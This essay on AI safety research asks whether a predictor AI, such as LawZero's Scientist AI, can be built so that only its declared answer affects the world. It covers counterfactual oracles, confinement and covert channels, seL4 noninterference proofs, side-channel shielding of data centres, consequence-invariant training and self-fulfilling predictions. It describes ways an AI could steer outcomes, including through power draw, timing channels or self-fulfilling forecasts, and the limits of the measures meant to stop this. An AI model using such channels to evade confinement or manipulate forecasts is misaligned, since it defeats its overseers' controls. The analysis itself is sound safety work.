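To use the default, the designers must also work out what the world would have been like if it had happened. A model that follows the machine's complete run needs at least as many possible states as the machine has. An outside observer with a larger computer could build one in principle, though it would be impractical. The predictor itself cannot contain such a model, because any part of a machine has fewer possible states than the whole if the rest can vary at all. (Wolpert's limit on self-prediction has a different basis and would apply even to an infinitely fast computer.) A partial model can still be enough. The town's forecaster needs only a figure for its own power use, which is 2 and easy to store.

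Holtman describes a kind of world model that could accommodate a default run. Its starting state is a list of physical objects, which might include apples, paperclips and the transistors in the AI's own computer. Designers can edit the list before the system uses it, for example by adding an imaginary protective barrier around the computer. They could similarly replace the computer's actual run with a default one. Holtman warns that some sensor readings might lead the system to put objects in the wrong places, in which case the edited list would still describe the surroundings incorrectly.

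The cut cannot cover every effect of the run if the predictor learns from scores, because the answer must still affect its own score. Otherwise every answer would get the same score and training could not improve the predictor. This effect is also physical. A commenter on the forum post about counterfactual oracles objects that a physical system computes the loss, and that this system is not causally independent of the oracle. A run that disturbed the grading computer's memory could lower the recorded penalty without changing the forecast or the load. The post recommends isolating the answer until grading and then using a simple measure of distance. This leaves less room for such interference but does not rule it out.

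### Every effect, or every effect on the target?

Covering every effect on the target is a more modest aim. The town's score depends only on the forecast and the load. If a heavy run also warms a nearby river, the warming can't change the score unless it changes the load. So the designers don't need to replace the whole run. If the run affects the load only through its power draw, they can replace the power draw and the announcement and leave the rest of the computation unchanged.

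This shortcut depends on a narrow target, but Bengio and colleagues intend their predictor to answer questions about a vast range of statements in ordinary language. The default has to include heat if somebody asks about the river's temperature, and electromagnetic emissions if somebody asks about radio interference near the building. As the range of questions grows, the cut needed to cover every target approaches one that covers every effect people can describe. It still doesn't have to fix the position of every air molecule, because nobody asks about those.

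Effects outside the target may be harmful even if they never influence a score, and a cut in the score doesn't prevent them. Armstrong and Levinstein try to limit such effects directly, by penalising an AI for the difference it makes to the world. They acknowledge that whatever an AI does or doesn't do affects where particles end up, and that these differences grow with time and sometimes become important by accident. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then decides a very close election, partly because of having eaten apricots instead of biscuits. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, because all sorts of small events could have swung the election. They therefore compare only the probabilities of coarse facts, using millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock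 exchange.

One version of the penalty leaves out the content of the AI's message, $O$. If $X$ means that the AI is on, $\neg X$ that it is off, and $V_w$ is the list of values that the chosen variables take in world $w$, the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \big| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \big|.$$

The comparison only makes sense if the same message is possible with the AI off, so a backup system sends a random message in that case. The penalty discourages running effects but does not restrict the message, which Armstrong and Levinstein stress can still be very dangerous. A cut at the output does the reverse, since it removes the message's influence from the score and does nothing about running effects.

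The penalty is hard to apply to effects that come from simply running the machine. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the AI's own electricity consumption can't be one of the variables, because it depends too directly on whether the AI is on. The whole county's consumption could be one, if the AI's share is likely to be lost in the noise.

The computer's effect isn't lost in the town's load. Suppose the only variable is whether the load exceeds 101 MW. The probability of that is about 16% with the computer off, 84% after a light run and almost 100% after a heavy one. The penalty is 0.68 for a light run and 0.84 for a heavy one, so most of the heavy run's penalty comes from running the computer at all. In a county whose load had a standard deviation of 100 MW, a light run would change the probability of exceeding any given level by less than one percentage point.

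## Can a machine be built whose only effect is its declared output?

In the town, two runs that release the same forecast can draw different amounts of power, so the released number doesn't determine the load. Widening the cut addresses this by adding to the output variable. Engineers could instead change the machine until all runs that release the same number look the same from outside, which would make a narrow cut at the released value complete.

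Computer security researchers have worked on nearly the same problem since the early 1970s. They want to run a program on secret data without its side effects revealing the secret. The difference is that they worry about side effects that vary with the secret, while for a predictor the side effects that matter are those that vary with details of the run that the released answer does not record.

The two aims differ over constant effects. Security methods address only the varying effects of running a computer, but one that draws exactly 12 MW all day still raises the town's demand for electricity.

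### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program. Existing methods could stop the program from reading the customer's other files. Stopping it from passing the data to the program's owner was harder, and Lampson named this task the *confinement problem*. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

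Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories. Storage channels are places, such as files, where one program writes and another can read. Legitimate channels exist to carry information but can carry more than they should, such as the bill for the service. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is. A predictor's running effects belong in this last category. (*Side Channels*, a textbook chapter, uses "covert channel" only for deliberate leaks and calls accidental ones side channels.)

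A confined program must keep no memory between calls. LawZero's predictor meets this rule, at least as software. Forbidding such a program from calling any other program would then be enough to confine it, but Lampson considered this impractical because even sharing processor time involves the operating system and can affect other programs.

The alternative is *masking*, in which the customer decides in advance what the program will put into every legitimate and covert channel. The operating system then makes the program conform, for example by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Masking is a physical counterpart of the default run in a path-specific objective. The objective scores the forecaster as if the default run had taken place, while masking makes the real run look like the default from outside.

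Masking works only for channels that somebody has listed, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Shrinking an effect doesn't close a channel either, because suitable coding can get information through any nonzero effect, though perhaps very slowly. Since full enforcement may be expensive, Lampson suggested that customers who could accept some leakage should limit its rate instead.

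### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a mathematical version of this goal, called *noninterference*. SRI, the institute where researchers developed the theory, explains that one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can affect what the second later sees.

Suppose Ann and Bob share a machine on which each has a button. The machine counts their presses separately and shows Bob his own count. If the presses come in the order Ann, Bob, Ann, Bob, then Bob's screen shows 2. If we delete Ann's presses and start again, it still shows 2. Ann does not interfere with Bob if this works for every sequence of presses $\alpha$:

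$$\text{view}_{\text{Bob}}(\alpha) = \text{view}_{\text{Bob}}(\alpha \text{ without Ann's presses}).$$

If the screen showed the total number of presses, Bob would see 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so Ann would interfere.

Suppose again that the counts are separate, but that the machine takes one second to process each press and Bob has a watch. His count reaches 2 after four seconds if Ann also uses the machine, and after two seconds if she doesn't. With the same machine, Ann does not interfere if Bob's view consists only of the screen, but she does if it includes the watch.

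A predictor can't satisfy the plain definition, because its answer has to influence what people see. We can instead require that runs with the same answer look the same. With $g(m)$ for the answer that run $m$ releases, as before, the requirement is

$$g(m) = g(m') \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{view}(m) = \text{view}(m').$$

This is the condition for a complete cut, with a list of observations in place of the target. (If the machine behaves randomly, we compare probability distributions.) The cut is complete if the list includes everything through which a run can affect the target. We can prove mathematically that a design meets the requirement for a given list, but whether the list is long enough depends on physical facts.

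### The seL4 proof

The best-known proof of this kind for a real system is about seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and when they run. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the microkernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a form of noninterference. A computer checked every step of the proof.

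The system divides programs into partitions, and a policy lists which partitions may send information to which others. The theorem compares two possible states of the computer that agree on partition $p$, the scheduler, and every partition that may send information to $p$, but can differ in any other way. After any number of steps, $p$'s contents are still the same in both. If the town ran its forecaster and its control scheme in separate partitions on one server, and the policy permitted no flow between them, the forecaster's data could not affect anything the control scheme reads from memory.

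In this proof, a partition can observe the contents of the processor's registers, the memory it has permission to read and the kernel's records about it. It can measure time only coarsely, by counting timer ticks. Partitions take turns on a fixed schedule, so the forecaster cannot change whose turn it is. But the proof does not cover finer timing differences, such as a program running more slowly because another program has displaced its data from a cache. Murray and colleagues thought that nobody could fully eliminate these differences on modern commodity hardware.

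The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct. The computer must have a single processor, its devices must not write directly to memory, and only the timer may interrupt a running program. (Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some types of processor.)

The work took about 51 person-months, on top of the roughly 25 person-years spent earlier proving that the kernel meets its specification. It also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One arose because the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so one partition's deletions could depend on what another partition held. Murray and colleagues dealt with it by restricting how users may configure the system.

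Nearly half of the effort went into making the kernel's specification more deterministic. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, explain why a vague specification is dangerous. Suppose the designers have a random-number generator in mind and specify only that the function returns an integer. A program that returns a secret number also meets that specification, so a high-level description can be correct and still permit a leak.

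The proof also can't detect a leak through hardware that its model omits. If engineers moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, the proof might still succeed. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that confidentiality holds only for channels visible in the model, and that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute".

### Adding the clock

*Time Protection* (2018) proposed that operating systems should prevent programs from affecting each other's speed, just as they already isolate programs' memory. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledged that seL4's verification did not model time and so could not support any claim about timing channels.

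Under this method, the system gives each program its own share of the larger caches. The small caches and other performance aids inside the processor core are too small to divide, so the system resets them whenever it switches between programs. It then waits until a fixed moment, late enough for the slowest possible reset to finish, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing.

Buckley and colleagues proved that this method extends a kernel's confidentiality to timing through the processor's hidden state, provided that the kernel already has the ordinary confidentiality property, touches only memory in the current program's share and performs the switch correctly. The proof assumes that a running program can observe everything inside the core, its own share of the larger caches, any part of them that overlaps with the kernel's shared data, and the exact time on the clock. This list is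 much longer than the one from 2013, but it leaves out temperature, power draw, electromagnetic emissions and sound. The proof also assumes a single core.

One known channel runs through the kernel's own code in the cache. In a test, its capacity was 9.6 thousandths of a bit when two programs shared a copy of the kernel. With separate copies, it fell to 0.1 thousandths, no more than sampling error would produce.

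Full protection requires hardware support. Sison recounts in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026) that the x86 and Arm chips the researchers tested had no instruction for resetting many parts of the core, so some channels could not be closed. An open-source RISC-V processor now has such an instruction. Buckley and colleagues report that it adds about 0.4% to the silicon and takes no longer than clearing the core's data cache.

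As of late 2026, nobody has completed the proof for seL4's actual code. The project stopped when its funding ran out and restarted in January 2025, according to the research group's project page (Trustworthy Systems, *Time Protection*). The researchers first planned to have the kernel's specification record every address the kernel touched, but this broke hundreds of existing proofs. They now try to show that the kernel never holds a reference outside a fixed set of addresses. Liang demonstrated a proof method for the C code on a small part of the kernel in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (2025). Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026) that the proof for the abstract model was still in progress.

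These proofs concern programs that are totally isolated from each other, whereas a predictor has to send its answer to somebody. The nearest case is a one-way connection, but even that can leak information backwards. If the sender and receiver share memory, the receiver's reads can change how quickly the sender later accesses it. Sison's group has built connections that avoid this, for instance by having the kernel copy the message between separate areas of memory, but has not yet verified them. A large predictor would also run on thousands of accelerators rather than on one core of a simple processor.

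### Keeping facts out and keeping facts in

One argument from AI alignment research is that it's much easier to stop information from entering a computation than from leaving it. If a program is a deterministic mathematical function and the machine computes it correctly, the result depends only on the inputs that somebody supplied. It would be the same on a different computer in a different country, so it can't contain any information about this computer or the room around it.

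An outside observer can learn about a computation with an accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or a magnetic probe, because the physical process gives off information. The program can't learn about its surroundings in this way, because its result is the same whatever the physical details are. On this view, developers could prevent an AI trained for a narrow task from learning any particular facts about, say, virology, as long as its training data did not contain or imply them.

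To run deterministically, a program must have no access to a clock, a network or a source of randomness, and it must combine the results of parallel calculations in a fixed order. Programs on blockchains already run this way, because thousands of computers have to agree on the result. The argument's proponent expected that AI developers could do the same on graphics processors with no noticeable loss of speed.

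Hardware faults are an obvious exception, since a corrupted bit of memory is a physical event that changes the result. The proponent cited a US government study of high-performance computing clusters that found 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults therefore lies between

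$$\frac{0.2}{10^9} \times 10^6 = 0.0002 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{20}{10^9} \times (3 \times 10^6) = 0.06.$$

Even at the high end, only about one in 17 such training runs would contain a fault, and the fault would be close to random.

The estimate grows with the size of the run. A job that used 50,000 processors for 100 days would take 120 million device-hours, which gives an expected 0.024 to 2.4 faults. This assumes one memory device per processor. With ten per processor, the expected number would be ten times higher.

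Commenters raised two main objections. The first is that ordinary arithmetic can reveal facts about the machine. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of addition can change the result. In a common number format, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. If eight processor cores each add up part of a list, the rounding errors in the total reflect how the list was divided. The number format also reflects its human designers' choices. The proponent replied that many of these choices are natural ones that any engineers might make, and that developers should filter out details that vary between manufacturers. The objection seems right but limited, because a fixed number format reveals lasting facts about the hardware but not current conditions such as the weather.

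The other objection is that real hardware never computes a function perfectly. Heat, the charge in memory cells and design errors in processors can all cause faults, and these depend on physical conditions in ways that faults from cosmic rays do not. Error correction makes faults rarer without eliminating them, and a single usable flaw might be enough to defeat the barrier. The proponent conceded that the barrier can't be perfect but still expected it to hold if developers made a decent effort.

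For a predictor, deterministic execution would rule out anything like the evolved circuits that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. It would not reduce running effects such as power draw, or remove the advantage of heavy runs in the town. That advantage doesn't depend on the forecaster's program sensing the load through a stray physical channel, because the designers measure the load and feed the result into training.

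### Distance, shielding and constant power

Engineers who can't remove a physical effect can try to weaken it, keep people away from it or make it constant.

| Measure | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | What outsiders can pick up from emissions beyond a set range | Space, and testing of equipment |
| Metal enclosure | Radio emissions | Construction and inspection |
| Filters on cables | Rapid variations in current | Equipment, and some lost power |
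| Fixed running time | What the duration reveals | Every run takes as long as the slowest |
| Constant power draw | What the power draw reveals | Every run uses as much power as the heaviest |

Governments have long experience with the first three. According to *Side Channels*, NATO countries began spending billions of dollars a year on shielded equipment in the 1960s, and realised after the Cold War that usually nobody had been listening. They now rely more on distance. Their rating system sorts equipment by the distance at which its emissions are safe from eavesdroppers (1, 20, 120 or 1,200 metres), so an organisation can put its most sensitive work furthest from the fence and shield only what it must. Full protection is still expensive. Filtering and properly separating the hundreds of cables that leave an air base's operations room can cost millions.

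For AI data centres, the most detailed estimate comes from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the result of a three-week survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It asks how inspectors could make sure that AI chips communicate only through monitored cables. The calculation uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which limits the rate $C$ at which a channel can carry information:

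$$C = B \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $B$ is the range of frequencies available, $S$ the power of the signal and $N$ the power of the noise. To hold a channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, for example, the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, and the inspectors can add noise of their own. MIRI estimates that the parts for a full set of defences would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers.

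That estimate depends on tolerating a leak of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, so the limit suits MIRI's purpose. Other purposes need stricter limits. According to *Side Channels*, designers of high-security computers once considered one bit per second a good result, but a 256-bit encryption key would leak at that rate in under five minutes.

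A limit in bits per second is a poor guide to a predictor's running effects, because a signal's rate is unrelated to the size of its consequences. In the town, a heavy run switches on the control scheme and a light run usually doesn't. This switching conveys at most one bit per forecast, but it changes the load by several megawatts. MIRI leaves out heat altogether because it varies too slowly to carry much information. Filters don't help with slow changes in power draw either, because they have to let the grid's ordinary current through, and a run that draws an extra 10 MW for an hour just uses more of that current.

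Making every run the same deals with this more directly, but each aspect of the run has to be equalised separately. *Side Channels* notes that giving every encryption the same number of clock cycles doesn't equalise the power it uses. The town's engineers would have to equalise power as well, and the level they chose would matter. Suppose they made every run draw 12 MW, as much as the heaviest. All runs would then affect the grid in the same way, so heavy computation would no longer have an advantage in the score. But demand would average 112 MW during every run, so the leak's worst effect, switching on the control scheme, would happen almost every time.

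They could instead forbid runs above 2 MW and give up any accuracy that heavier computation might bring. Or they could put a large battery between the computer and the grid. If one run in ten is heavy and each run lasts an hour, the average draw during runs is 3 MW, and the battery would need to supply an extra 9 megawatt-hours for each heavy run. The draw from the grid would stay at 3 MW as long as heavy runs didn't come too close together. But the computer would still give off six times as much heat in a heavy run as in a light one, so the battery wouldn't help if someone asked the predictor about the temperature of a neighboring river.

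## Does a safe predictor need a cut that covers everything?

In the town, a heavy run has an advantage because it steadies the load that the designers use to score the forecaster. If they scored the forecaster on something its runs could not change, a heavy run would strain the grid just as much, but training would not reward the strain. A predictor might be safe without a cut for every running effect if its training doesn't reward those effects and they do little harm by themselves.

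Suppose one adjustable setting $\theta$ in the forecaster's program affects both its announcement $a$ and its power draw $r$, and write $\ell(a, r)$ for the expected penalty. By the chain rule, a small change in the setting changes the penalty at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r}\,\frac{dr}{d\theta}.$$

The announcement term, with $da/d\theta$, gives credit for a better forecast. The power term, with $dr/d\theta$, gives credit for changing the load through the power supply. The power term is zero if every candidate program draws the same power or if the power draw cannot affect the score. In the first case, the draw still raises the town's demand, but a search over programs cannot change that effect.

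| How the designers train the forecaster | Does its power draw affect the town? | Can training select that effect? |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates draw 12 MW, scored on today's load | Yes | No |
| Candidates draw 2 or 12 MW, scored on today's load | Yes | Yes |
| Candidates draw 2 or 12 MW, scored on last year's load | Yes | Not for what it does to the load |

### Training on records that already exist

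Bengio and colleagues remove the power term without cutting anything, by training only on existing records. Consequence-invariance keeps the actual, predicted and intended effects of released answers out of the training objective, the rule that updates the predictor, and the rule for choosing which checkpoint, or saved version, to keep. Designers keep the dataset fixed throughout a training run, add no measurements from deployment, and compare checkpoints only on measures computed from the fixed data.

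LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the game. The footballer's play makes the prediction come true whether or not anybody hears the prediction, so the example fits running effects better than announcements. Scoring the footballer on past tournaments would remove the advantage, because the footballer can't change their results.

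The written requirement covers only the consequences of releasing answers, but the fixed dataset extends the protection to runs. If the meter readings were recorded before training began, neither an announcement nor a heavy run can alter them. This holds whether the run acts through power, heat or an undiscovered channel, whereas a cut needs a default for each of them. If the meter supplies new readings while the training computers draw power from the same grid, the candidates' runs can affect the data again. Even with a fixed dataset, a run could corrupt the memory that holds its own penalty, because the requirement restricts the training algorithm and not the hardware.

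Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, for any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged.

In their example, a counter on a number line moves one step left or right. The chance of a step right equals the released forecast of that step, if the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range comes true, so accuracy alone doesn't favour any of them. A predictor could therefore steer the counter to position 5 by making a step right more likely when the counter is below 5 and a step left more likely when it is above. But a predictor with mirror symmetry can't do this. If it pushes the counter right from 3, it must push it left from −3, and steering to 5 requires a push right from both.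 It could still steer to 0, which is its own mirror image. The training process must have this symmetry, but the imperfect predictors it produces along the way need not, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the property is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

### What the safety bound assumes

A training process with no reward for harm could still produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on how likely this is. They choose a harmful event $H$ and call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, subject to the software's safety check, raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set threshold compared with never answering. They then group predictors into narrow bands with nearly equal training loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training multiplies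 that fraction. At every step of training,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be small because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that can seriously harm 100 users only if the safety check wrongly passes 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this as an illustration and don't assume independence, but the result depends on it. If one fault caused all the errors,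 the fraction would be 1%.

They expect $C$ to be small because nothing in consequence-invariant training points towards the dangerous predictors, which leaves only accidental correlations. Nobody can currently compute $C$ or $R$ directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute a claim that $R$ is small, but failing to find them would not prove it. For a deployment to be safe, the ideal Bayesian answers must also be safe behind the same check. Even if each release is acceptable on its own, many releases could add up to a serious risk.

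The bound gives almost no information about running effects, because it measures danger by comparison with a system that never answers, and the machine runs in both cases. Bengio and colleagues note that if no answer can influence $H$, the set of dangerous predictors is empty. A forecaster whose power draw overloaded the grid every day would therefore count as safe, as long as its answers played no part. The theorem also treats a predictor as a function from questions to numbers, so two programs that give the same answers are the same predictor, even if one needs far more computation. And the reason for expecting $R$ to be small doesn't apply to simple overloads, because drawing 12 MW takes no coordination between thousands of answers. The part of the safety case that still applies to running effects is the fixed dataset.

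### Retraining, rival designs and inner goals

The town will eventually want a forecaster trained on newer records, which will include days when the old forecaster was running. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later training run. Because the current run never uses future data, it does not reward a predictor for manipulating them.

This reply works as long as all candidates face the same records. Suppose the first forecaster happens to do heavy runs, so the meter shows a steady 105 MW. The candidates to replace it can learn from those readings that heavy runs keep the load at 105 MW, but none of them gains by planning its own heavy runs, because the readings have already been recorded.

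The incentive can return when each design is judged on records that it helped to create. For example, two companies might sell forecasters and retrain them every month on their customers' meter readings. One company's forecaster does light runs, predicts 102 MW and has an average squared error of 1. The other's does heavy runs, predicts 105 MW and has an error of 0. Towns that buy on track record will choose the heavy forecaster, even though neither company's training rewarded heavy runs.

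Bengio and colleagues rule this out for designers who follow their method. They forbid choosing checkpoints by errors measured after deployment and, more generally, letting deployment outcomes determine which future predictors are kept. They also accept that training a predictor on feedback from its own interactions would bring the pressure back. But their bound covers one training run on one dataset, and customers can still favor predictors with good track records. Engineers also compare designs on speed and electricity cost, which are effects of running the predictor, although this usually pushes consumption down.

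Training could also produce an *inner optimiser*, a part of the network that searches for outputs that serve its own objective, even without any reward for that objective. Bengio and colleagues answer that the bound does not depend on where the errors come from. To cause the harms they consider, an inner optimiser would have to keep the safety check's estimates wrong in a coordinated way. Such errors raise the training loss and are rare among predictors with the same loss. The optimiser would also have to do this without memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might hold beliefs that it cannot express in language, which their checks would miss.

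That answer is weaker for running effects. A program can vary its power draw without changing its answers, so its loss doesn't rise. Training still gives no reason to expect such a program, and some uses of power would be as improbable as a coordinated deception. For example, sending a message through the power cable requires an elaborate pattern that an arbitrary network is very unlikely to produce.

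### Blindness to consequences

Removing the reward for influence doesn't determine how a system will behave once it can influence outcomes. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data, which contain no cases where its own prediction changed the outcome. A system that ignores its influence and one that exploits it could fit those data equally well. They call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it predicts, including the connection through copies of itself. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and know of no training method that makes it more likely.

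Rubi and Johannes are more hopeful about avoiding a related problem, in which an oracle chooses whichever self-fulfilling prediction would score best. Suppose an event has an 80% chance if the oracle announces 80%, and a 30% chance if it announces 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score will announce 80%, because the outcome is then less uncertain. An oracle that just reports its estimate has no reason to prefer either number. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce the second kind, since calculating which report would score best takes extra computation that doesn't improve its score on historical data.

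The predictor of Bengio and colleagues is not blind in this sense, because it has to forecast the effects of released answers when asked. Fitting past outcomes alone does not single out one predictor. Their partial solution to this ambiguity is an objective with a single minimiser, the Bayesian posterior over every permitted query, including queries about the effects of releases. It is still an assumption that real training would get close to the posterior on questions with no recorded outcome.

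Blindness would help with running effects too. Rubi and Johannes describe one kind of oracle that has an accurate model of the computer it runs on but doesn't identify that computer with itself. In the town example, it would count the computer's 2 MW like any other customer's demand and announce a forecast of 102 MW.

They also distinguish accuracy at the time of a forecast from accuracy in hindsight. An oracle that maximised accuracy in hindsight would use any later opportunity, including later runs, to make an old forecast come true. If it had announced at five o'clock that the load at six would be 105 MW, it could make that forecast correct with a heavy run at six on an unrelated question. Historical data cannot distinguish the two kinds of oracle. LawZero's design makes it harder for the predictor to fulfil its old forecasts by giving it no memory of them.

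### Removing the choice of answer

Heitzig sees the danger in an oracle's choice among several answers that would each come true, rather than in its influence. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do.

Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced. Heitzig's rule replaces the choice among them with a fixed set of probabilities, $C$. Write $f(C')$ for the startup's chance of success if people adopt the set $C'$ as their forecast. The report must satisfy

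$$C = \{ f(C') : C' \subseteq C \},$$

so it contains exactly the chances that could result if people acted on some part of it, or on no answer at all. Many sets can satisfy this equation, but one of them lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports that one.

Suppose the startup has a 40% chance if the oracle says nothing. Announcing 40% discourages investors and lowers the chance to 31%. Announcing 31% lowers it again, and the sequence approaches 10%. If people respond only to the midpoint of the reported range and the report must be an interval, the rule gives 10% to 40%. The variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives 10% to 90%, which is more even-handed but less informative. In Heitzig's own version, a wide range also unsettles the founder, and the smallest set consists of a block from 10% to about 26% plus scattered points up to 40%.

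The rule treats the outcome as a function of the report alone, but in the town the outcome also depends on how the computer produced the report. After a light run, the load averages 102 MW if the forecaster announces nothing, so the rule returns 102. After a heavy run, the load is 105 MW whatever the forecaster announces, so the rule returns 105. Although the rule fixes the answer for each run, a system that could choose its run could therefore still choose its answer. Heitzig's argument still applies if the designers also fix the run by a rule, for instance by allowing every question the same amount of computing.

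### Harm without an incentive

Removing an incentive may not be enough. Farquhar and colleagues stress that it protects only the parts of the world that are stable, meaning hard to harm by accident. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places, but stays shut if somebody fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Similarly, software that makes users type a phrase before deleting their files protects against slips but not against an intruder.

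Their simulated recommender, taken from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, shows what can happen without stability. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each of several small neural networks chooses an article for each user and earns a point for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and users become slightly more interested in the topics they see. The networks learn by gradient descent for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps copies of the best networks replace the worst.

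Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score that decides which networks get copied, and ran the experiment with 100 random seeds. Simulating users' preferences under random recommendations slowed the drift slightly more than the other two defaults they had proposed. The extra computation lengthened training by less than 15%.

Users' preferences still drifted somewhat when the recommender chose at random, and an accurate recommender moved them faster because it showed people the same topics more often. An older remedy, which moves networks between groups of users at every step, was also tested. It reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but later made the networks more accurate and increased the drift. The simulation assumes that people come to like what they see, so it can't be used to estimate how much real preferences would move, but it does show that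 good performance alone can cause harmful drift.

This argument applies to running effects. A computer that draws 12 MW whatever program it runs changes the town without any incentive to do so, like the random recommender. Real grids are not always stable in this sense either. For example, no training score rewarded the mass disconnection of data centres in Northern Virginia in July 2026. Other running effects, such as faint radio noise from a well-shielded building, are probably stable enough to ignore, but engineers have to judge each one separately.

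### Effects that come with good performance

Armstrong and Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) that correlations can make a cut fail even when the causal diagram is right. In their example, a game company's system matches new players against stronger opponents who carry an expensive mace, so the new players overrate the mace and buy one. To remove the system's incentive to do this, the designers score it on what players would have bought with their original opinion of the weapons.

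But watching an expert use a mace also teaches players how to use one. In the company's data, players who learn mace skills also come to overrate the mace. A model in which the new skill causes the purchases therefore fits the data as well as one in which the inflated opinion causes them. If the system uses the skill model, restoring the original opinion in the model doesn't change the predicted purchases, and the system goes on promoting the mace. Data on players with the skill but the original opinion would show which model is right, but such players rarely or never occur.

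Some of the method's developers replied that lacking an incentive to influence a variable had never ruled out influencing it as a side effect, and they changed their terminology to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

The same confusion could defeat a cut on the forecaster's power draw. Suppose heavy runs always finish late and the load on those days is always 105 MW. A model might attribute the steady load to the late finish, perhaps because operators respond to it. Replacing the 12 MW draw with 2 MW in that model would leave the load at 105 MW, so heavy runs would keep their advantage. The designers could separate the effect of the power draw from that of the late finish by making some light runs finish late.

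Training on a fixed dataset avoids this problem because it doesn't require estimating what the load would have been after a different run, but the plainer side effect can still occur. Suppose heavy runs use weather data better and so halve the average squared error on last year's records. Consequence-invariant training will then favour them through the announcement term, even though the power term is zero. Once in use, the forecaster will draw 12 MW and switch on the control scheme almost every time it runs. If it was trained only on days when no such computer was running, its forecasts will also be about 5 MW too low on average. The same trade-off arises when LawZero's predictor averages over sampled explanations.

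Preventing such harms requires limits on the machine as well as careful training. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI's predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. If the boundary is too small, some risks are never addressed, and if it is too large, the designers are responsible for things they can't control. For the town's forecaster, a boundary around the announcement would leave out the power supply, while one around the whole regional grid would include other people's generators.
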